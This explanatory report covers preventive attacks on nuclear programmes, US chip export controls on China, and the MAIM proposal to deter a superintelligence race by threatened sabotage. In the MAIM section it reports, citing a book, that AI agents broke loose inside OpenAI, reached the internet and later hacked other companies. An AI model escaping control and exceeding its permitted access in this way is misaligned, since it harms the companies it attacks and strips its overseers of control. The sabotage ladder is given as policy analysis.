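The best-known operation was Stuxnet, a computer worm generally attributed to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted to it. The Bush administration saw it partly as an alternative to an Israeli air strike. Its designers knew in detail how Iran's Natanz plant controlled its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed until they broke, while the plant's operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and estimates of the delay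 range from almost nothing to two years.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% needed for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The United States was negotiating with Iran and expected another round of talks on 15 June. Israel attacked on 13 June, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan.

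American intelligence estimated that before the strikes Iran could probably have built a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, and that afterwards it would have needed nine months to a year (Middle East Eye, 2026). By these estimates, the strikes added about half a year. Barnes and Cooper reported in the New York Times an early American assessment that the delay was less than six months and that Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium before the strikes.

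WSVN reported that Israeli officials estimated a setback of two years, assuming Iran could rebuild undisturbed, which Israel said it would not allow. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that American analysts tend to count the time Iran needs to build a weapon it can deliver, while Israelis count the time it needs to build a crude device.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time the United States mostly avoided nuclear targets, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). In May American intelligence still thought Iran was nine months to a year from a bomb.

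These estimates give two different measures of the delay. The time Iran would need to build a bomb had grown by only about six months. But in June 2025 Iran could have had a bomb by December at the latest, while in May 2026 the earliest date was February 2027, at least 14 months later. Iran evidently hadn't made up the lost time while under threat of further attack. Neither figure shows when Iran will get a bomb, since there is no proof that it had decided to build one.

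The strikes also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's programme. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of uranium as highly enriched as Iran's, but inspectors have not seen Iran's since the bombing began. They had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day of the first strikes. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

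Perry World House (2026) judged in November that efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to coerce it into negotiating the programme away, had not so far succeeded. By then Iran had faced almost two decades of sabotage and two wars, and it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### What predicts an attack

Individual cases can support almost any lesson, so it helps to look at all of them together. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to do this after the Syrian raid. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they explain that they collected every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, in war or peace, and every known case in which a state seriously considered an attack but held back. Without the second group, the data could not show what makes a state decide against attacking.

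States attacked rivals' nuclear programmes sixteen times between 1942 and 2007. Most of the attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's programme. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria as peacetime strikes. These raids modestly delayed the targets' programmes. The wartime attacks achieved less because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where to aim. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi plants escaped attack because the United States did not know they existed.

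A history of violent conflict between two countries is the clearest predictor of whether one will seriously consider attacking the other's nuclear programme. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated its effect at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers. This confirms the calculations, but not the judgements about which historical episodes counted as serious consideration.

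The target's form of government matters too. Every non-nuclear state whose nuclear programme was attacked was non-democratic, while democracies such as Britain, France and India built the bomb without being attacked. Fuhrmann suggests that other governments find authoritarian leaders less predictable and so more frightening.

The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and China is authoritarian. On these two measures, an American attack on China is more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. But the Korean War ended in 1953, and the pattern comes from too few attacks to be given much weight.

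In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a war with Iran. They also expected an attack to achieve little, since Iran had many sites, perhaps some secret ones, and the expertise to rebuild. An attack did come, but only after Israel and Iran had fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, which fits the rule about earlier violence. Fuhrmann and Kreps also seem to have been right that it would achieve little.

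In an earlier paper also called *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found no support for the idea that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters states from attacking nuclear programmes. States accepted substantial harm to themselves if the threat seemed serious enough. But the study covers targets without nuclear weapons. Iraqi or Iranian retaliation could be painful, as when Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American base in Qatar in 2025, but it could not destroy the attacker. The finding therefore doesn't show whether fear of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme.

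### Did nuclear weapons protect the target?

Answering that requires comparing targets that had nuclear weapons with targets that did not. Excluding Iran, Fuhrmann's survey lists ten pairs of countries in which the first considered attacking the second, or had prominent people calling for an attack, but did not carry one out.

| Considered attacking | Target | When | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
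|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950s | Yes |
| United States | China | early 1960s | No |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Not by Fuhrmann's count |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No |
| Libya | Israel | 1981 | Yes |
| India | Pakistan | 1982 to 1987 | No |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Not by Fuhrmann's count, though India had tested a device in 1974 |
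| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 | No |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | No |

Seven of the ten held back from attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons, so something besides the threat of nuclear retaliation must restrain states. India approved a strike on Pakistan but called it off at the last minute, partly for fear of condemnation. The Soviet Union asked for American help against South Africa but did not get it. The United States made a deal with North Korea, which later built nuclear weapons.

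Fuhrmann mentions only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state. In 1991, when it was already losing a war with the United States, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and missed by a wide margin.

The pattern has two possible explanations. A nuclear arsenal may deter attack, or states may see little point in attacking once it is too late to stop a rival from getting the bomb. The second explanation would not apply to AI. China and the United States have had nuclear weapons for decades, but neither has superintelligence, so each could still try to prevent the other from getting it. The best evidence that the arsenal itself deters attack is the Soviet Union's decision not to attack China in 1969, when China's arsenal was small enough that destroying it might still have seemed worthwhile. This is weak evidence because it is only one case.

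Covert action follows the pattern less closely. *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Horschig 2024) uses a broader definition that includes assassination, sabotage and hacking, and counts 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination is the most common method. The examples include cyberattacks in 2022 on national laboratories in the United States, which has more nuclear weapons than any country except Russia. Nuclear weapons evidently don't prevent attacks that are deniable and kill nobody. A state that wanted to hold back a nuclear-armed rival's AI project would have more precedents for hacking it than for bombing it.

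### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the main evidence that nuclear-armed states sometimes act to stop each other's dangerous projects. Rendall and colleagues cite it for this point and add that a state would be most likely to risk nuclear war over AI if its rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers discussed diplomacy, a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, and many of them at first favoured the air strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. It did so in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove US missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later estimated that the chance of war had been between one in three and even.

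Kennedy took this risk over a fairly small change in the balance of power. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, doubted that the missiles in Cuba made much military difference. If a president would accept such odds over a small change, it is hard to be confident that a government would do nothing while a rival acquired the means to disarm it.

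But Kennedy did not attack. He chose an option that left the next decision to Khrushchev, and he made concessions to get the missiles removed. His demand was also simple, and compliance was easy to check because American spy planes could be used to count the missiles and confirm that they left. The missiles were in Cuba, close to Florida, and the United States had overwhelming conventional forces in the area. A Chinese government worried about an American AI project would have none of these advantages.

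The crisis could also easily have gone worse. Washington did not know that the Soviet Union already had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba for use against an invasion, so the options Kennedy rejected were more dangerous than he and his advisers realised. This suggests that in an AI race, a nuclear-armed state might well risk nuclear war even if it would not deliberately start one.

### How far the record applies to AI

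A nuclear programme is most vulnerable before it produces a weapon that could deter an attack. Israel could bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China already have nuclear arsenals, so a rival could not safely attack an AI project in either country, even at the start. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes open attack less likely than the nuclear record alone would suggest.

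Nuclear technology, like AI, has both civilian and military uses, and Osirak was officially a civilian reactor. But Iraq could lose a research reactor with little effect on its economy, while a strike on American or Chinese data centres would disrupt banks and hospitals along with any superintelligence project. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, which makes a nuclear programme easier to monitor than an AI project.

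The attacks that delayed nuclear programmes the most came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the least evidence and the weakest legal case. This problem would be worse with AI, because an early project looks like any other company's work. If the attacker waited for clear signs of danger, a strike on one site might destroy little of the project. Iran moved heavy containers of uranium before it was bombed, and an AI developer could move a trained model more easily by copying it to another site over a cable.

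AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. The Soviet test of 1949 and the Chinese test of 1964 made it clear that prevention had failed, and other governments then had to live with the result. Perry World House argues that militaries benefit from AI by slowly working it into their training and organisation, so even a great technical advance might not shift power on any particular day. Without a clear moment of success, a rival government may never be alarmed enough to act, but it may also never decide that it is too late to act. Iran, for example, has come close to a bomb without testing one, and its enemies have attacked it repeatedly.

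## US chip controls and China's response

The United States has been trying to slow China's AI since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This is the main case of one nuclear-armed state holding back another's AI, and it has involved no force. Unlike Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, American officials haven't demanded that their rival stop anything. They refuse to license sales, so China doesn't have to back down in public, and the United States never has to decide whether to carry out a threat. Export controls are therefore much safer than an ultimatum. But China can't end them by complying, so it has looked for ways to get around them and to retaliate.

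### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. It rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, for example, can do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992. The October 2022 rules set the threshold at 4,800, just low enough to cover the A100.

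Those rules covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections and went on selling China nearly the same chips under new names, the A800 and H800. BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs trained models quite well.

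Other rules cover the equipment China would need to make its own chips. According to a law firm's summary, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS added more kinds of machine to these rules in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The Netherlands has kept the most important machine, ASML's EUV system, out of China since 2019 at American urging.

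The United States can restrict goods made in other countries through its foreign direct product rules, which require an American licence for a product if its maker used certain American technology. TSMC, for example, relies on American software and machines, so it needs permission from Washington to make advanced chips for a blacklisted Chinese designer. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended these rules to more chipmaking equipment. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which helps explain why Huawei has been using up a stockpile of it.

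### From October 2022 to the rules now in force

The controls have not tightened steadily. President Trump's administration twice loosened them before tightening them again in November 2026.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | End of the exception for chips with slow connections; more equipment and countries | Tighter |
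| December 2024 | More foreign-made equipment; high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Permission to resume sales of the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the much stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

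The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule at the end of its term. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule included new controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The controls would have applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it, including the controls on weights.

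The H20 came back on the market after three months, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 was a much bigger concession. It calculates as fast as the H100, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the October 2022 threshold. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licences with case-by-case review.

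The conditions were fairly strict on paper. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that a seller had to show that the total performance of its exports would not exceed 50% of what it shipped to American customers, rule out military users, and name any customers in China and certain other countries who would use the chips remotely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pushed staff to approve sales faster.

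In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was partly responsible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing did not admit the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent until August, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland.

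Nvidia's sales to China of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, then jumped to $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or as much compute as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) links the halt to the departure of Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had argued for the sales, and to new American rules issued the day before.

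Those rules cover the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, often in Malaysia or Singapore. One, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, less than a hundredth of Horinger's capacity. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites.

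Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence for advanced chips, although the rule exempts qualifying American companies there. In May, BIS had reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

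It is too early to know how well the renting rule works. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That is many times the legal sales of Hopper chips to China.

### Have the controls slowed China?

US chip controls have almost certainly held back China's compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites executives at leading Chinese developers who call the shortage of compute a chief obstacle and blame the controls. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Executives who want chips have a reason to exaggerate. But Anthropic points out that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, who have their own reason to understate the effect.

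The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have probably constrained China more than the restrictions on chips. Chips are small, numerous and easy to use remotely, and smugglers may have supplied a third of China's compute. EUV machines are huge and come from a single company, so SMIC has had to do without them. Part of this effect predates the October 2022 controls, because the Dutch ban on EUV sales came first.

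For the first two and a half years, the chip rules mostly changed which chips China bought. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including 2.69 million that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the rules. The forecast assumed deliveries would go ahead as planned and excluded smuggled chips.

The effect on models is harder to judge, because Chinese developers have not faced anything close to a full embargo. After four years of restrictions, China's best public models are still within about nine months of America's. But Anthropic says that, according to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips, and Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's restricted Grace Blackwell chips. The nine-month gap therefore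 reflects leaky controls, and we can't tell from it how far behind China would be under strict controls or how close it would be with none.

Harithas argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to match the Americans. He thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, and Horinger, with about 113,000, suggests that he was right. But the largest American site now has the compute of more than a million H100s. Harithas expected China's approach to fail when a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030, which would mean the controls have not yet had their full effect.

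### Would tighter controls help?

Anthropic thinks tighter restrictions would widen the American lead over China. Its May 2026 paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes for smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and has stopped Chinese developers from copying American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing, so China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies reach in 2028.

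In the other scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the rules further. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up for this by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. It can also export cheap data centres with older chips, because smuggled, licensed and rented American chips help meet its needs at home.

The company has an obvious interest in this, but parts of its case do not depend on trusting it. For example, researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, which makes it harder for China to compensate for weak hardware with better software.

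The main objection to the controls is that they encourage China to build its own chip industry. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* warns that denying American chips will "only accelerate the drive for domestic alternatives" and reduce China's reliance on American technology. Nvidia's Huang made a similar argument, and his company had a great deal of money at stake.

China began building up its chip industry years before the US controls of October 2022, through its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) argues that stricter controls would now do little to strengthen that effort, because Chinese leaders know that Washington could cut them off at any time and they will subsidise their own industry anyway.

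The H200 was a rough test of whether access to American chips weakens China's wish for independence. Beijing refused most of the chips and told companies to buy Chinese ones. That is good evidence that selling chips now will not restore China's dependence on Nvidia. It is weaker evidence that the controls never sped up self-reliance, because a government that had not lost access in 2022 might have felt less need to refuse in 2026.

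Bresnick treats the controls as a delaying tactic, so their value depends on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come before 2030, while China still lacks EUV machines, a delay could decide which country makes them first. If they come in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up sales and influence for a lead it no longer has.

If the controls succeed, they would create a new danger, because a lead of up to two years, and growing, is the sort of rapid shift in power that makes preventive attack tempting. Anthropic expects a large American advantage to deter aggression and give Beijing reasons to cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a similar plan, in which the United States would build a healthy lead and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. On the other hand,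 Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly. The controls may therefore reduce the risk of hasty releases while increasing the risk of preventive war.

### How China has answered

Beijing has tried to get American chips while preparing to do without them. Bresnick reports that Beijing told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and chipmakers to buy half their tools domestically. Officials also told developers to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for "advanced AI research and development". This is a sensible way to ration good chips, and it guarantees customers for Huawei while its products are still inferior. The Chinese start-up Zhipu AI has released a model trained on domestic chips, but Bresnick notes that Chinese companies still depend on American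 hardware for most advanced work.

Rare earths gave China a way to change American policy. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. Bresnick writes that the restrictions "spooked" the Trump administration into seeking a truce over technology. The return of the H20 three months later fits that account, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested in November 2026 that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of smuggling because he wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

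This is deterrence by economic punishment, and it seems to have worked for a while. But it did not prevent the November rule, which Washington issued the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

That company is Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents compute to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. In another case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If the charge is true, those servers were worth slightly more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the third quarter of 2026.

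Anthropic says Chinese developers also copy American models, including its own, through distillation, by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and training on the answers they collect. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut that spares Chinese companies from building their own data sources. Distillation needs a fair amount of compute, so tighter chip controls might limit it too.

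Stealing a model's weights would be more serious, because the thief would get the whole system at once. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a state that falls behind has less reason to attack, since it can hope to steal the technology instead. The United States could also be tempted to steal. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's report for the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the country to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology" if China gets it first.

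Many Chinese companies have published their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models can win users abroad even when they are not the best. Anyone can remove their safeguards, and no government can recall or destroy them once they are on computers around the world. Washington has begun to respond. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry opposed the order, as China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. But Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic.

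China's official replies to the November rule were angry but confined to trade and diplomacy. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect Chinese interests. The commerce ministry threatened unspecified "countermeasures" if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement contains a threat to sabotage or attack American AI projects. A government planning sabotage might well say nothing in advance, so the absence of such a threat is only modest evidence about what China would do if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence.

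### Is China racing to AGI?

Most specialists think China's government is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least so far. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Chan (2026) describes an effort that runs from chips to applications, with AI as a powerful tool. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

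Some of the difference is about how AI will progress. American Affairs describes a Chinese school of thought that doubts ever larger language models will lead to AGI and puts more hope in robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. Perhaps the most influential Chinese view is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so using it widely matters much more to winning than being first to a particular model.

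Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, unfinished mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in October 2026. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

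The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, citing AGI in local government programmes since 2020 and AGI-linked targets in the national AI+ plan of August 2025. It also argues that the party wants both to build frontier AI and to spread it through the economy, and expects each to help the other. However, the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so an official target may be less ambitious than it sounds in English.

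Some Chinese companies are much clearer about their aims. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that most Chinese companies have different goals from American ones, but names DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who discuss AGI. Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. The Chinese government could quickly adopt such a goal if it decided that these companies were right.

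China's behaviour is better evidence of whether it is racing than its slogans are, but it is hard to interpret. Its companies spend far less than American ones, which could mean that they are not racing or that they can't afford to. With a seventh of the compute, China would look much the same in either case. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips is more informative. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would probably have taken every chip it could get and put off protecting Huawei's sales. But Chinese developers could use American chips abroad, so refusing imports limited them less than it seems.

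Harithas suggests that China would hide a serious attempt, for example by placing a large cluster in an industrial area where its electricity use would not stand out. He thinks the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance one or two years late. This is possible, but would be hard to reconcile with a chip shortage so severe that executives complain about it.

China is probably trying to stay close to the frontier without committing everything to reaching AGI first. Its leaders could change their minds, and American policy may influence them. Harithas describes the controls as half of a strategy to push China back and "catapult the United States toward artificial general intelligence". A Chinese planner who accepted that description would have good reason to think a race had already begun. The sales of H20 and H200 chips were evidence against this view, but they stopped in November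 2026.

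## The 2025 proposal to deter a race by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that the United States and China would each sabotage any project that seemed likely to give the other sole control of superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage could keep both from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering devastating nuclear retaliation. The proposal is much more confrontational than American chip controls, which slow China's AI projects without threatening to wreck them.

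MAIM is one part of a larger strategy, which also aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and to keep the United States from falling behind. But in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls MAIM the linchpin, and most of the criticism has focused on it.

### Why a rival might act whether the project succeeds or fails

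If an American company built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the United States might be able to design new weapons faster than China could respond to them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but think the speed of invention would matter more than any single weapon. If the company lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Chinese leaders could therefore have a reason to stop such a project even if they trusted American intentions or doubted American competence.

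The fear of new weapons assumes that a government can use its private companies' AI. Chinese analysts seem to share that assumption. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that reached superhuman skill at the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

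There is more evidence to support the fear of lost control than there was in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke loose inside OpenAI and got onto the internet in May 2026, then hacked other companies in July. The three writers campaign against building superintelligence, and these agents did not endanger any country's survival. But a foreign government could reasonably wonder how OpenAI would handle a much more capable system.

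A rival would worry mainly about the size of the lead. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney points out that China would be in little danger if its own models stayed nearly as good as American ones. The danger comes from what Hendrycks and his colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This could set off an intelligence explosion.

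### From spying to missile strikes

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, which runs from the mild and secret to the severe and obvious:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or paying local criminals to cut a data centre's cables.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres.
4. Physical strikes on data centres or their power supply.
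5. Attacks on things that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney, who gives the example of the criminals, also discusses killing leading researchers, using tactical nuclear weapons, and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States so that its electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics across the country.

Starting with milder methods gives the rival a chance to stop before anyone dies and lets the saboteur find out whether those methods work. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes sabotaging the project, which is deterrence by denial, from attacking anything else, which is deterrence by punishment and tends to escalate more easily.

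Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that such a standoff could go wrong, and they recommend several ways to keep it stable. Governments should tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how their responses would escalate. They should build data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should let each other inspect data centres, eventually with the help of AI, so that nobody destroys one that only runs a chatbot. They should also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival suspects a bid for dominance.

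There is some precedent for asking a country to leave one of its most valuable industries open to attack, odd as that sounds. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the standoff stable rather than to win a war. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM might want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and can attack with software instead of missiles. But criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, and keeping AI away from them is one of the strategy's own aims.

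### Is MAIM already in force?

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers and that governments should strengthen it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained in April 2025 that the paper blurred these two claims. A reply posted under their essay separates them. The descriptive claim is that states can spy on and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and would have good reason to if one pulled far ahead. The recommendation is that states keep those projects vulnerable even as the technology changes.

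There is decent evidence that large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to data centres that are too big and hot to put underground easily, lax security at most AI companies, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. But this vulnerability isn't enough to deter anyone by itself. If MAIM already worked as deterrence, developers would be holding back for fear of sabotage, and there is no sign that American companies are. When China protested against the chip rules of November 2026, it threatened nothing worse than trade measures.

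Supporters could answer that no project has yet come close enough to provoke an attack. That may be true, but it makes MAIM a prediction. Hendrycks and Schmidt themselves predicted in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that MAIM would "become the default regime".

Delaney tried to estimate how likely this is. In the review, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome the stabilising measures are supposed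 to prevent. These figures are one analyst's guesses. A reader who commented on the review used different numbers and got about 60% for a milder version, limited to cyberattacks and similar sabotage.

### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | To destroy the other's country | To disable the other's AI project, with wider attacks if that fails |
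| When it would act | After a nuclear attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| How visible the trigger is | Missile launches are hard to miss | Research advances gradually and mostly in private |
| Can it still act if the rival goes ahead? | Yes, with the weapons that survive | Perhaps not, if the finished AI can block sabotage |
| Can it repeat the threat after carrying it out? | Hardly, because both countries lie in ruins | Yes, but the victim will have repaired and strengthened its defences |

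Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and find each of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. For example, the victim of a nuclear attack can see it coming and knows who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that much of this is irrelevant because MAIM is not a promise to retaliate. They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A state doesn't have to survive a first strike to sabotage a project, and a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

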